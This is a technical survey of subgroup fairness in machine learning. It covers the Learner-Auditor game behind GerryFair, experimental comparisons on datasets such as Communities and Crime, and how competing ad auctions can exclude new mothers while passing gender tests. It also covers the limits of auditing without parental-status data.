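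The comparison slightly favors the solver, which began some of its searches for linear groups from GerryFair's answer. Hsu and colleagues had warned that commercial solvers get part of their speed from shortcuts and rounding that can produce errors, so a solver's report that no violation exists is weaker than a proof. But any group the solver finds is easy to check, and the groups it found show that GerryFair missed larger violations.

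Conjunctions are also easier for people to understand. In data on travel time to work, the worst conjunction the solver found was white women. The corresponding linear group was defined by a weighted sum of 18 terms, and nobody could tell from the formula who belonged to it.

### The game between Learner and Auditor

An audit identifies a problem but doesn't correct it. To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs, a Learner that chooses classifiers and an Auditor that chooses groups. The Learner tries to minimize a total made up of prediction errors and a fairness penalty, and the Auditor tries to maximize it. In the simpler version, each round goes as follows:

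1. The Auditor examines the mixture of all the classifiers trained so far and looks for the group with the highest score.
2. If that score exceeds γ, the Auditor places a penalty of a fixed size C on the group's gap. Otherwise it places none.
3. The Learner averages the penalties from all earlier rounds and trains a new classifier that minimizes errors plus the averaged penalties.
4. The new classifier joins the mixture.

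The Learner does not need a special training program, because the penalties only change how much each mistake counts. Suppose a group contains 20% of the people whose true label is negative, has too many false positives, and has an averaged penalty of 2. A false positive inside the group then counts as 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 ordinary errors, and one outside it counts as 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A false negative still counts as 1. These weights push the Learner toward fewer positive predictions inside the group and more outside it.

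With a penalty of 10, the costs would be 9 inside the group and −1 outside. The Learner would then gain by making more false positives outside the group, since raising the overall rate closes the gap just as lowering the group's rate does. If a false positive means wrongly labelling someone as dangerous, part of the improvement in fairness may come from harming more people outside the group.

The final product is a mixture of the trained classifiers. For each new person, the program picks one of them at random and uses its decision. A mixture can be fair even if none of its classifiers is. In the four-cell example, the program could use the original classifier half the time and its mirror image, which accepts only black women and white men, the other half. Everyone would then have a 50% chance of a yes, and every group would score 0. But two identical applicants may get different decisions,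 and in this example the decisions are no more informative than coin tosses.

In this game one side's gain is the other's loss, and a classical result shows that such a game has an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The Auditor could raise the total by penalizing any group still far above the limit, and the Learner could lower it by switching to any more accurate mixture that met the limit. With a large enough penalty, the Learner's mixture at equilibrium is therefore approximately the most accurate one that meets the limit.

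Kearns and colleagues give two ways to reach it. The one with the stronger guarantee uses a method called Follow the Perturbed Leader, in which the Learner adds random noise to the accumulated costs before each training run. The number of rounds is polynomial but can be very large. For 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 6.6 million rounds, each with many training runs. The guarantee also assumes that both programs solve their learning problems perfectly, so it doesn't contradict auditing being computationally hard.

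The four steps above describe the alternative, fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. It uses no random noise and needs only one response from each side per round. Mathematicians have proved that it eventually reaches equilibrium in games of this kind, but not that it does so in a polynomial number of rounds. Kearns and colleagues used it in their experiments because it took much less computation.

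They also set C to 10, which was too small for their theorem to be useful. The theorem allows the final mixture to exceed γ by at least 1/C, or 0.1, but the worst score they found without any fairness constraint was below 0.03. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the scores they measured.

### The experiments of 2018

Kearns and colleagues first tested the method on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities that combines the 1990 census with police and crime records from the 1990s. The classifier had to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, so always answering "low crime" gave an error of 0.30. The classifier could use all 122 features, while the Auditor could use 18 of them, mostly the racial makeup of each community and of its police force, and the average incomes of different racial groups. Both programs used linear regression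 to search for linear threshold functions.

Most runs had settled after about 8,000 rounds. By varying γ, Kearns and colleagues obtained a range of compromises between error and unfairness. At one end, the error was about 0.12 and the worst score about 0.025. At the other, the Auditor found no unfairness and the error was about 0.21. That increase in error removes half of the classifier's advantage over always answering "low crime".

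In the four-dataset follow-up, Kearns and colleagues compared this method with training for equal false positive rates on each protected attribute separately.

| Dataset | Prediction | Records | Protected attributes | Error without using any features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | High violent crime | 1,994 | 18, on race | 0.30 |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 2,053 | 4, on race, income, age and gender | 0.49 |
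| Student | Course performance | 396 | 5, including age, gender and alcohol use | 0.47 |
| Adult | Income of at least $50,000 | 2,021 | 3, on age, race and gender | 0.50 |

On Communities and Crime, subgroup training reduced the worst score from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. The false positive count in the worst-treated group was off by about 52 communities at the start and by fewer than 10 at the end, while total errors rose by about 80. Training on single attributes also reduced subgroup unfairness, but by much less. On Law School, single-attribute training did almost as well as subgroup training. Law School's small number of protected attributes doesn't explain this, because Adult had even fewer and still showed a large gap between the two methods.

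On the Student dataset, subgroup training removed all measured unfairness and added about two percentage points of error. The single-attribute method reached a score of 0.002 at best and added over three points. The methods did differ on these records, but the dataset has only 396 students, so a score of 0.002 amounts to less than one false positive. We shouldn't expect the same difference in another class of students.

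Fictitious play also worked less smoothly on Adult than on the first dataset. The error and the worst score were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds. A few classifiers trained on single attributes had better subgroup fairness than the best ones from subgroup training, which could not happen if both programs solved their learning problems perfectly. Kearns and colleagues argue that the method remains useful without convergence, because each round produces a classifier, and users can measure each one's error and worst score and choose among them.

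An Auditor that relies on linear regression might overlook the worst groups. To check this, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes on Communities and Crime to two, the percentages of white and black residents. They then computed the scores of 400 linear groups directly. Before any correction, 61% of the groups scored above 0.02, with too many false positives in mostly white communities and too few in mostly black ones. The pattern had reversed by round 7 and again by round 13, but the swings became smaller, and by round 1,301 no group scored above 0.0028. The Auditor was therefore not overlooking any group with a large score when there were two attributes. The check doesn't cover the 18 attributes of the main experiment, where a search is much more likely to fail.

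All these figures come from the records used for training. Kearns and colleagues wanted to see whether the method could find good compromises at all, and left tests on new records for later work. The figures also depend on which attributes the Auditor was given. The 18 it used did not include other features in Communities and Crime that Kearns and colleagues say arguably deserve protection, including some on gender. Since each record describes a community, a "subgroup" in that dataset is a set of towns with similar populations. The experiment shows that the algorithm can equalize error rates across such sets, but doesn't test how any classifier treats black women as individuals.

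### Comparisons since 2025

GerryFair has since become a standard point of comparison. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes the version in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. Newer studies have compared it with other methods on records not used in training, which the 2018 experiments did not do.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* compared GerryFair with a simple penalty on each attribute's gap and with a new method that constrains single attributes, pairs and sufficiently large subgroups together. All three performed about equally well on the full Adult dataset (48,842 people, four protected attributes) and on Dutch census data (two protected attributes). On a set of online comments, the single-attribute penalty left more subgroup unfairness than GerryFair did.

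The Adult result differs from the 2018 result, in which single-attribute training left a large subgroup gap. The two studies differ too much to tell why. The newer one used 24 times as many records, compared rates of positive decisions instead of false positive rates, and scored the 16 full combinations of attributes instead of linear groups. The disagreement suggests that whether single-attribute constraints are enough depends on the measure and the sample as well as the population.

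On Communities and Crime, the new method was fairer than the single-attribute penalty by both measures, and left smaller gaps on single attributes than GerryFair. This dataset shows how few examples each combination of attributes can have. With two values each, the 18 attributes have 262,144 possible combinations. The 1,994 communities fall into just 1,180 of these, and only five combinations each contain more than 1% of the communities.

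Němeček and colleagues replaced the game with their solver. The solver begins with a classifier that ignores fairness, finds a group that violates the limit, adds a constraint for that group and solves the problem again. It repeats this until it finds no violation. In one dataset, 12 protected attributes produced about 56 million conjunctions, but an average of ten constraints was enough. Across all five datasets and both kinds of group, the solver never needed more than 47 constraints.

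For each dataset, training used 10,000 records and testing used another 10,000, usually with a limit γ of 0.01. The solver's classifiers met the limit on the training records and lost little accuracy. On the test records, those trained with conjunctions often exceeded the limit, mostly by less than half of its value. GerryFair enforced its limit less reliably. On data about public health coverage, it was less accurate than the solver and violated the limit even on the training records.

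The solver's advantage comes with limits on which classifiers can be trained. Němeček and colleagues trained mainly linear models, each within four hours, and had trouble with more complex sets of rules. They suggest combining their search for groups with faster training methods, which would bring the procedure closer to the original game.

Both methods depend on having the protected attributes. GerryFair discards any record that is missing one of them. The doubly-regressing method can still use such a record for the groups that its remaining attributes define, and it achieved a better balance of accuracy and fairness when the researchers deleted some values from Adult. But this helps only when other records contain the attribute. Němeček and colleagues mention caregiving as an attribute that affects the gender pay gap but may be missing altogether. A classifier that equalizes outcomes by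 gender could then disadvantage male caregivers, and a search through groups defined by gender would not find them.

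## How job advertisements can miss mothers and still pass a gender test

An employer can bid to reach mothers exactly as it does for other women and still never reach a mother, because another advertiser will pay more to reach her. Dwork and Ilvento use this case to show how a subgroup can miss out on advertisements even when nobody wants to exclude it. They study composition, where several decision systems jointly determine what happens to a person, and prove that systems that are fair separately can be unfair together. They also describe how an advertiser could close a gender gap while its job advertisements still reach no mothers.

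### Competition for one slot

*FairJob* (2024), which presents a dataset for studying fairness in online systems, explains that when someone opens a web page with advertising space, advertising companies bid for the space in an automated auction. Dwork and Ilvento reduce this to two advertisers and one slot. Each advertiser uses a classifier, possibly a randomized one, to decide whether to bid for a person. If only one advertiser bids, its advertisement appears. If both do, a tie-breaking rule picks the winner. The rule may always favor the same advertiser, choose at random or depend on the person, so the results also apply outside auctions, such as when a student must choose between a free school breakfast and an exam preparation class held at the same time.

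Each advertiser has its own standard of individual fairness. For the job advertiser, people with similar qualifications should have similar chances of seeing its advertisement, whether or not they want to buy household goods. The household goods advertiser applies the same rule to people with a similar interest in its products, whatever their qualifications.

Take two people who are equally qualified for a job, so that the job advertiser bids on each with the same probability q. A home-goods advertiser, which wins every tie, bids on one of them with probability p₁ and on the other with probability p₂. Their chances of seeing the job advertisement are

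(1 − p₁) × q and (1 − p₂) × q.

If q is 50%, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 20%, the two people's chances of seeing the job advertisement are 5% and 40%. Both advertisers have met their own standards, since the two people differ in how likely they are to buy household goods. But that difference now determines who sees the job advertisement.

Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks and any tie-breaking rule, there are two classifiers that are each individually fair when run alone but unfair when they compete. The only condition is that each task has at least one pair of people who are neither identical nor completely different for that task.

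The theorem shows that such classifiers exist but doesn't show that they are common. Dwork and Ilvento simulated groups of 100 students whom a university could invite to either a seminar or a pizza lunch held at the same time. They trained an individually fair classifier for each event and then combined the two. When pizza took precedence, about 20% of the pairs of students had chances of a seminar invitation that differed by more than fairness allowed. The average violation was 7 percentage points, and the largest in a group was typically 39. Breaking ties with a coin toss halved the largest violation for the seminar but created violations for the pizza lunch too. The students' qualifications were random numbers, so the simulation shows that large violations can easily arise, but not how often they do in real advertising.

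Advertisers can also each pass a group test such as conditional parity, which requires equal rates of positive decisions among equally qualified people, and fail it when they compete. The share of qualified women who see the job advertisement is the share the employer bids on minus the share it bids on but loses to rivals, and the same is true of men. If the employer bids on qualified men and women at equal rates, the advertisement reaches them at equal rates only if the employer also loses them at equal rates. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that if a rival's target audience overlaps more with one group than with the other, after allowing for how the system breaks ties, then some pair of classifiers satisfies conditional parity separately but not in competition.

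### The new mothers

Dwork and Ilvento describe the case of new mothers in words and diagrams, and the following numbers fit their description. There are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and 40 of each are new parents. A home-goods advertiser bids on every new mother and nobody else, because new mothers are its most valuable customers in the long run. It always outbids the job advertiser, which knows people's gender but not whether they have children.

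At first the job advertiser bids on a random half of the men and a random half of the women. Its 50 bids on women include about 20 on new mothers, and it loses all of those. Its advertisement reaches 50 men and 30 women. The advertiser notices the difference and starts bidding on five sixths of the women, while still bidding on half of the men.

| | People | Reached at first | Reached after the correction |
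|---|---|---|---|
| New mothers | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Other women | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| New fathers | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Other men | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| All women | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| All men | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The gender gap is now 0, but all 20 additional advertisements went to women who are not new mothers. New mothers make up 0.2 of the population, and their rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so their subgroup score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Before the correction, the overall rate was 40% and their score was 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the correction slightly increased the measured unfairness to them. New fathers still see the advertisement as often as other men. Dwork and Ilvento add that mothers' careers may stall if they keep missing job advertisements.

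*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists adjusting bids by gender as a possible remedy when one advertiser targets men and women and a competitor targets only women. This adjustment can equalize the number of men and women who see an advertisement, but it doesn't control which women see it.

*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) found that correcting each part of a system separately can also make lending less fair. Suppose two lenders each reject 20% of the people who would repay in each of two groups. For the first group, the lenders use separately trained classifiers whose errors are independent, so only 4% of the people who would repay are rejected by both. For the second group, both lenders buy the same classifier, so they reject the same 20%. Each lender treats the groups equally, but 96% of the people who would repay in the first group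 get at least one offer, compared with 80% in the second. In experiments with Lending Club data, making each lender's classifier fair often made the combined result less fair.

### Socially meaningful subgroups

Dwork and Ilvento call a classifier subgroup unfair if it fails conditional parity for any "socially meaningful subgroup" once membership in that subgroup counts as a protected attribute. To apply this to the example, an auditor adds a column that records who is a new parent and compares equally qualified women:

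Pr[ad | qualified, woman, new mother] = 0

Pr[ad | qualified, woman, not a new mother] = 5/6

Dwork and Ilvento let the context determine which subgroups are socially meaningful. Besides mothers, they mention women who dress in a particular style. Kearns and colleagues instead fix a group class G in advance so that a program can search it. No program can search all socially meaningful subgroups, because nobody has a list of them. But Dwork and Ilvento's definition does cover groups that nobody has recorded, and it does not give small groups less weight. The word "meaningful" also rules out groups put together afterwards, such as everyone who happened not to see the advertisement.

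Individual fairness would forbid this result without naming mothers. Two equally qualified women are at distance 0 for this job, so they must have the same chance of seeing the advertisement. But someone would have to supply the distances and find out each woman's actual chance, including the effect of competition.

The geometric mean could also reveal the problem, even without data on parental status. Mossé (2023) uses it to compare the chances of different groups' members, in a study of decisions that combine several classifiers. The geometric mean of 100 numbers is the hundredth root of their product, so a single 0 makes it 0. In the example, the ordinary average is 50% for both men and women, but the geometric mean is 50% for men and 0% for women, which would reveal that some women have no chance of seeing the advertisement. However, the auditor would need to know each woman's chance,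 and a record of whether she saw the advertisement once doesn't provide that.

### When a gender test finds nothing from the start

In the example, the gender test initially detected a gap because the home-goods advertiser took only women away from the job advertiser. If the rival's targets are unrelated to gender, there is no gender gap for the test to detect.

Dwork and Ilvento call two tasks unrelated if a person's protected attributes and qualification for one task don't help predict their qualification for the other. They prove that competition between unrelated tasks preserves conditional parity if each classifier treats equally qualified people alike and the tie-breaking rule is the same for everyone. Under these conditions, the competing task takes the same share of people from each protected group, so rates that were equal remain equal.

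Suppose the home-goods advertiser values new fathers as much as new mothers and wins the bidding for all 80 new parents. The job advertiser still bids on half of everyone and now reaches 30 men and 30 women. The gender gap is 0 without any correction, but no new parents see the job advertisement. New parents make up 0.4 of the population and their rate is 30 percentage points below the overall rate of 30%, so their score is 0.12, which is higher than the mothers' score in the original example.

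Dwork and Ilvento give a similar example about health. A hospital advertises cancer screening to older adults and checks that the advertisement reaches each race equally. A grocery delivery service competes for the same advertising slots and mainly targets women. When the grocery service wins those slots, older women don't see the screening advertisement, but the hospital still passes its test by race if each race has the same proportion of women at every age. The hospital could discover the problem by also comparing men with women, since gender is often on record. It is harder to discover that a job advertisement misses mothers, because parental status usually isn't on record.

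After the job advertiser's correction, a person's gender no longer helps to predict whether they will see the job advertisement, so the competition with the home-goods advertiser looks like competition between unrelated tasks. Dwork and Ilvento warn that programs that repeatedly adjust their bids to achieve parity may learn to make the same correction, excluding a subgroup without anyone intending it.

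### Why subgroup fairness doesn't catch it

If parental status were among the auditor's protected attributes, an audit for subgroup fairness would detect the exclusion of mothers in the example at any limit γ below 0.1. When gender is the only protected attribute, G contains no group of mothers. The scores for men and women are both 0 after the correction, so the job advertiser passes under even the strictest limit.

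Dwork and Ilvento conclude that the protections proposed by Kearns and colleagues, and by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, may be ineffective under competition because employment data are unlikely to include parental status. Their claim is strongest when no other recorded information helps to identify parents.

The missing attribute is only part of the problem for multicalibration, the requirement proposed by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, because multicalibration concerns the accuracy of predictions. All 200 people in the example are qualified, so a predictor that gives each a 100% probability of being qualified is perfectly calibrated for mothers. Adding parental status to the records would not change this or help the advertisement reach any mothers.

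Dwork and Ilvento concede that composition isn't the only way a subgroup can be excluded, since a malicious advertiser could avoid mothers on its own. They stress competition because it can exclude a subgroup even when the employer is honest, and because an employer can't easily predict which subgroups its competitors will want most.

An employer could also create the competition on purpose. Dwork and Ilvento imagine an employer that wants to hire men for a technical job. It advertises a second job, in team management, that many women are qualified for, and bids aggressively to show them that advertisement. The women then see it instead of the technical one, even though the management job has only one opening. Dwork and Ilvento compare this to the illegal practice of steering minorities toward less desirable credit cards.

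The order in which an employer or lender considers people can have a similar effect. If jobs or loans are limited and parents come later in the queue, fewer parents will get them. The order may look random with respect to talent and gender, and the pattern would be hard for the system to detect without data on parental status.

### Bids and delivery

Even if the auditor had data on parental status, it would not reveal the exclusion of mothers in an audit of bids. The job advertiser bids on five sixths of new mothers and five sixths of other women. The difference between them only appears when the auditor counts who saw the advertisement. This table gives the worst subgroup score that each kind of audit would find, before and after the job advertiser's correction:

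| What the auditor counts | Attributes available | Worst score at first | Worst score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids | Gender | 0 | 0.083 |
| Bids | Gender and parental status | 0 | 0.083 |
| Advertisements shown | Gender | 0.05 | 0 |
| Advertisements shown | Gender and parental status | 0.08 | 0.1 |

After the correction, only an audit that counts the advertisements shown and includes parental status reveals that mothers are missing out. The audits of bids find a score of 0.083, but that is because the advertiser now bids on more women than men. An auditor who looked only at bids would approve the strategy that reached 50 men and 30 women and object to the one that reached 50 of each.

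Dwork and Ilvento make the same point more generally. A fair system may need a classifier that looks unfair on its own, even one that uses parental status. To reach mothers, the employer would have to outbid the home-goods advertiser for them, and it would need to know who they are to avoid overpaying for everyone else. But an auditor who saw a hiring system treat mothers differently might well suspect discrimination.

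Dwork and Ilvento suggest that a classifier could come with a description of the people expected to reach it and of what other systems will do with its decisions. An auditor could then judge the classifier in context. But competitors may not want to share this information, and some of it may be private.

### Auctions that respond less sharply to bids

The platform that runs the auction could also change how it chooses the winner. In an ordinary auction, a tiny difference in bids can determine which advertisement someone sees. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, give the example of two similar job seekers, Alice and Bob, and two job advertisers. One advertiser bids slightly more than the other for Alice but slightly less for Bob, so the two job seekers see entirely different advertisements. If one job is much better,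 the person who is shown the other loses out badly.

Their auction picks the winner partly by chance, and small differences in bids change each advertiser's chance only slightly. It begins by assigning the slot in full to each advertiser, which adds up to far more than 100%. It then takes away the surplus, mostly from the lowest bidders, who may be left with no chance of winning. If no advertiser's bids for two people differ by more than a factor of λ, then in one version of the auction their chances of seeing any particular advertisement differ by at most

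1 − 1/λ².

For bids within 10% of each other (λ = 1.1), the limit is about 17 percentage points. This version always achieves at least three quarters of the highest-bid auction's value to advertisers. In tests on Yahoo search advertising data, the method achieved more than 90% over a wide range of settings.

The platform doesn't need to know anyone's race, gender or parental status, because it can tell from the bids which people are similar. An auditor separately checks that the bids are fair. But this doesn't protect the mothers in the example, because the home-goods advertiser bids heavily on them and not at all on other women. No finite λ covers that difference, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The advertiser may also be doing nothing wrong. Dwork and Ilvento consider it debatable whether home-goods advertisers should bid more for women in general, but they think different targeting is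 clearly justified for products such as maternity clothes.

A page with two slots could show new mothers both advertisements. *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022) extends this kind of auction to several slots, still on the condition that the bids are not discriminatory. But as Dwork and Ilvento observe, adding slots only postpones the problem, because a page has limited room. If three companies outbid the employer for new mothers, a second slot still won't show those mothers the job advertisement.

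### Choosing the advertiser before looking at the person

Dwork and Ilvento propose a simpler remedy that removes the competition. They call it RandomizeThenClassify, and it works in three steps:

1. The platform sets a probability for each advertiser, which is the same for every person.
2. When a person arrives, the platform uses these probabilities to pick one advertiser at random.
3. Only that advertiser's classifier runs. If it returns yes, the advertisement appears, and if it returns no, the slot stays empty.

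Suppose the platform in the example tosses a fair coin between the two advertisers, and the job advertiser returns to its original strategy of choosing half of everyone. Each qualified person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so every subgroup scores 0. On average, the advertisement reaches 25 men and 25 women, including 10 new mothers and 10 new fathers.

Neither the platform nor the job advertiser needs to know who is a parent. The coin toss multiplies everyone's chance of seeing the job advertisement by the same number, so people whom the job advertiser treats equally still have equal chances. The same is true of groups, including groups that nobody has recorded.

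The method removes only unfairness that comes from competition. If the job advertiser's own classifier avoided mothers, for example by rejecting people with a recent career break, the coin toss would not correct that. The advertiser would also have to undo its earlier correction, because if it kept choosing five sixths of women and half of men, it would reach about 42 women and 25 men.

The method shows advertisements to fewer people. The job advertisement now reaches 50 people, compared with 80 at first and 100 after the correction. The home-goods advertiser reaches 20 new mothers instead of 40. Empty slots rise from 80 under the original strategy to 130, which a platform that earns money from advertising is unlikely to welcome.

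The loss was similar in the simulation with seminars and pizza, where RandomizeThenClassify reduced the value of the invitations by about 50%. Increasing each student's chance under both classifiers by 10% reduced the loss to about 40%. The job advertiser could make up for more of its loss, because everyone in the example is qualified. If it chose all of them instead of half, it would reach 50 men and 50 women, including 20 new mothers. It would reach as many people as it did after its correction, but everyone would have the same chance. The home-goods advertiser could not do this, because it already bids on every new mother. Dwork and Ilvento expect that practical adoption will require methods that show more advertisements.

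They also describe a remedy that leaves the competition in place. The job advertiser works out how often each person is still available after the rival has chosen, then randomly ignores some of those available more often. Suppose the home-goods advertiser takes new mothers only 80% of the time, leaving them available 20% of the time, and never takes anyone else. The job advertiser would consider every available new mother but only one in five of the other people. If it still chose half of those it considered, it would reach 10% of every group, or 20 people in all.

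This remedy fails if the home-goods advertiser always wins, as in the original example, because mothers are then never available. The job advertiser could then treat everyone equally only by showing its advertisement to nobody. Unlike RandomizeThenClassify, the method also requires the advertiser to know each person's availability, which here depends on whether she is a new mother. Engineers face a similar obstacle in recommender systems, which combine several models to decide what to show a user. According to *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2019), corrections made while such a system is running typically require users' demographic data, which are often unavailable.

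## What cannot be seen or repaired when the attribute is missing

In the example of the new mothers, neither the job advertiser nor its auditor had data on parental status. Without that data, an auditor may never discover that mothers are missing out, and a classifier may be unable to reach them even after someone has discovered the problem.

A feature missing from the classifier is easy to confuse with an attribute missing from the audit. Dwork and Ilvento blame features missing from the job advertiser's classifier, but in the framework of Kearns and colleagues, the auditor's list of attributes, x, defines the protected groups. Parental status could be in x, in the features x′ that only the classifier receives, or in neither. The framework leaves out the case where the auditor has the attribute and the classifier doesn't.

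### Four combinations of access

| Auditor has parental status | Classifier has parental status | Can the auditor detect unfairness to mothers? | Can the developer repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the classifier can offset the cause, for example by bidding more often for mothers |
| Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes, if other features reveal enough about who is a mother, or if the platform removes the cause |
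| No | Yes | Not in general | Possibly, but the auditor can't confirm it |
| No | No | Not in general | Only with a remedy that works for every group, such as a coin toss between advertisers, and the auditor can't confirm it from the records |

In the second row, an employer asks applicants about children on a separate form and withholds the answers from the program that ranks the applicants. In the third, a platform lets advertisers target parents but gives outside researchers only users' gender.

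According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to provide it, or the records are inconsistent. Even with complete data, an auditor can vouch only for the tests performed, because *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair.

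### Two campaigns with identical records

Take the 100 qualified women from the example. Forty are mothers, and 50 of the 100 see the job advertisement. At least two different campaigns fit those totals:

| | Saw the advertisement | Did not see it | Share who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First campaign: mothers | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| First campaign: other women | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Second campaign: mothers | 20 | 20 | 50% |
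| Second campaign: other women | 30 | 30 | 50% |

Suppose two campaigns show an advertisement to the same 50 of 100 women and differ only in which of the women are mothers. The first excludes all mothers, and the second treats them like everyone else. An auditor whose records contain only each woman's gender, qualification and whether she saw the advertisement has the same file in both cases.

The two campaigns produce the same file, so a deterministic audit of that file must give both the same verdict. It will either miss the unfairness in the first campaign or wrongly report the second as unfair. Randomizing the audit doesn't solve this. If it reports unfairness with probability r, it is wrong about the first campaign with probability 1 − r and about the second with probability r, and at least one of these probabilities is one half or more.

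An auditor with unlimited computing power and a hundred million records in the same proportions still could not tell the two campaigns apart, because the records lack the information needed to distinguish them. This differs from the limits on computing time that Kearns and colleagues, and Huang and Juba, proved.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove a general version. In their setup, the auditor has two files. One contains people's features and the decisions about them, and the other, such as a census, contains features and group membership. The auditor can't match individuals across the files, so for each combination of features, the auditor learns what share of people belong to the group and what share got a yes, but not what share of group members got a yes. In the example, the number of mothers who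 saw the advertisement could be anything from 0 to 40.

Kallus and colleagues show that if both group membership and the decision are uncertain for some people with the same features, the data cannot determine the difference between the groups' rates, however large the files are. They call any single estimate from such data "fundamentally spurious". The difference can be determined only if, for every combination of features, either group membership or the decision is certain. If all 100 women had seen the advertisement, the auditor would know that all the mothers had. An auditor whose records identified every mother indirectly would also know what share of the mothers had seen it.

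An auditor can also get an answer by making an assumption, but the assumption itself may determine the answer. A common one is that group membership and the decision are unrelated among people with the same features. All the women in the example have the same recorded features, so this amounts to assuming that mothers see the advertisement as often as other women. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) instead averages the results from every combined dataset that fits the separate files, and in its experiments this average came close to the true value. In the example, giving equal weight to every number from 0 to 40 produces an average of 20, which is right for the second campaign but badly wrong for the first.

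The auditor needs to know both parental status and exposure to the advertisement for the same people, but a sample is enough. Suppose the auditor interviews ten of the mothers, chosen at random, and none has seen the advertisement. In the second campaign, the chance of this would be only about 1 in 4,600, so the auditor can use these ten linked records to distinguish the two campaigns, which would be impossible even with a hundred million unlinked records.

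### Same features, same bids

Suppose the auditor now has parental status and has found the problem, but the job advertiser's classifier still can't use it. If mothers and other women have the same recorded features, the classifier must bid on both with the same probability q. Let w₁ be the chance that a bid on a mother wins the slot and w₂ the chance for another woman. The shares of the two groups that see the advertisement are

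q × w₁ and q × w₂.

The two rates are equal only if w₁ = w₂ or q = 0, which means bidding on no woman. Changing q multiplies both rates by the same factor. In the original example, w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1, so no single mother gets the advertisement, whatever the value of q.

The calculation assumes the chances of winning are fixed, but the employer could raise w₁ by offering more money for every woman, and the platform could change both chances. The coin toss between advertisers works because it makes w₁ and w₂ equal.

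With parental status as an input, the advertiser could bid on mothers with probability q₁ and on other women with probability q₂, so that

q₁ × w₁ = q₂ × w₂.

If the home-goods advertiser takes only half of the mothers, w₁ is 0.5. The job advertiser can then bid on 80% of mothers and 40% of other women, and its advertisement reaches 40% of each group. But if the job advertiser can't outbid its rival for any mothers, w₁ is 0, and the two rates can be equal only at 0, even if it knows who the mothers are.

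### Using features that mothers share

Recorded features usually do differ between groups. Suppose 30 of the 40 mothers have had a recent career break, compared with 15 of the 60 other women, and the home-goods advertiser still takes half of the mothers. The job advertiser doesn't know who is a mother, but it can bid on every woman with a career break and on one in five of the rest. This table compares the share of each group that sees the advertisement under three strategies:

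| | Women | Bids on half of all women | Bids based on career breaks | Bids based on parental status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers with a career break | 30 | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Mothers without one | 10 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Other women with a career break | 15 | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Other women without one | 45 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| All mothers | 40 | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| All other women | 60 | 50% | 40% | 40% |

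Bidding on career breaks closes the gap between mothers and other women, and the advertisement still reaches 40 women in all. But the largest benefit goes to women with a career break who aren't mothers. Mothers who kept working are worse off than before, although the correction was meant to help mothers. An auditor who compared only mothers with other women would approve the result and miss another case of fairness gerrymandering.

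Such a repair requires some combination of features that is at least w₂/w₁ times as common among mothers as among other women. In the example, a career break is three times as common among mothers, and w₂/w₁ is 2, so the repair works. If the home-goods advertiser took 80% of mothers, w₂/w₁ would be 5. The job advertiser could then do no better than to bid only on women with career breaks, which would reach 15% of mothers and 25% of other women.

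Designing the repair still requires data on parental status, even though a classifier can run without it. To work out these bids, the advertiser has to know that 75% of mothers and 25% of other women have had a career break, and how often it loses each group to its rival.

A simpler method is to guess who is a mother and apply the rule that would work if every guess were correct. If the job advertiser knew parental status, it would bid on 80% of mothers and 40% of other women. If it instead treats every woman with a career break as a mother and all other women as non-mothers, it reaches 35% of actual mothers and 50% of other women. This only narrows the gap from 25 percentage points to 15. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that such substitutions generally fail to achieve statistical parity. The bids in the table succeed because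 they account for how often the guess is wrong.

### Treatment disparity and impact disparity

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied this kind of repair. They say that an algorithm has treatment disparity if it formally treats members of different groups differently, for example by using gender as an input, and impact disparity if outcomes differ across groups, even unintentionally. The terms come from US employment discrimination law, but Lipton and colleagues warn that an algorithm can meet the technical criteria without meeting the law's aims.

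Bidding on career breaks avoids both disparities, at least between mothers as a group and other women as a group. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes. These methods use the protected attribute during training to equalize outcomes, but the resulting classifier doesn't take it as an input.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this drawback with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past hiring in the data was based only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. An ordinary classifier was 96% accurate but hired women at 26% of the rate for men. A disparate learning process raised that ratio to 105% by favoring long hair. It was only 74% accurate, rejecting several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hiring some long-haired men with much less.

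Few employers would record hair length, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate. To imitate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The remaining features, such as country and field of interest, revealed little about gender, so a model given one man and one woman could tell which was which only 59% of the time.

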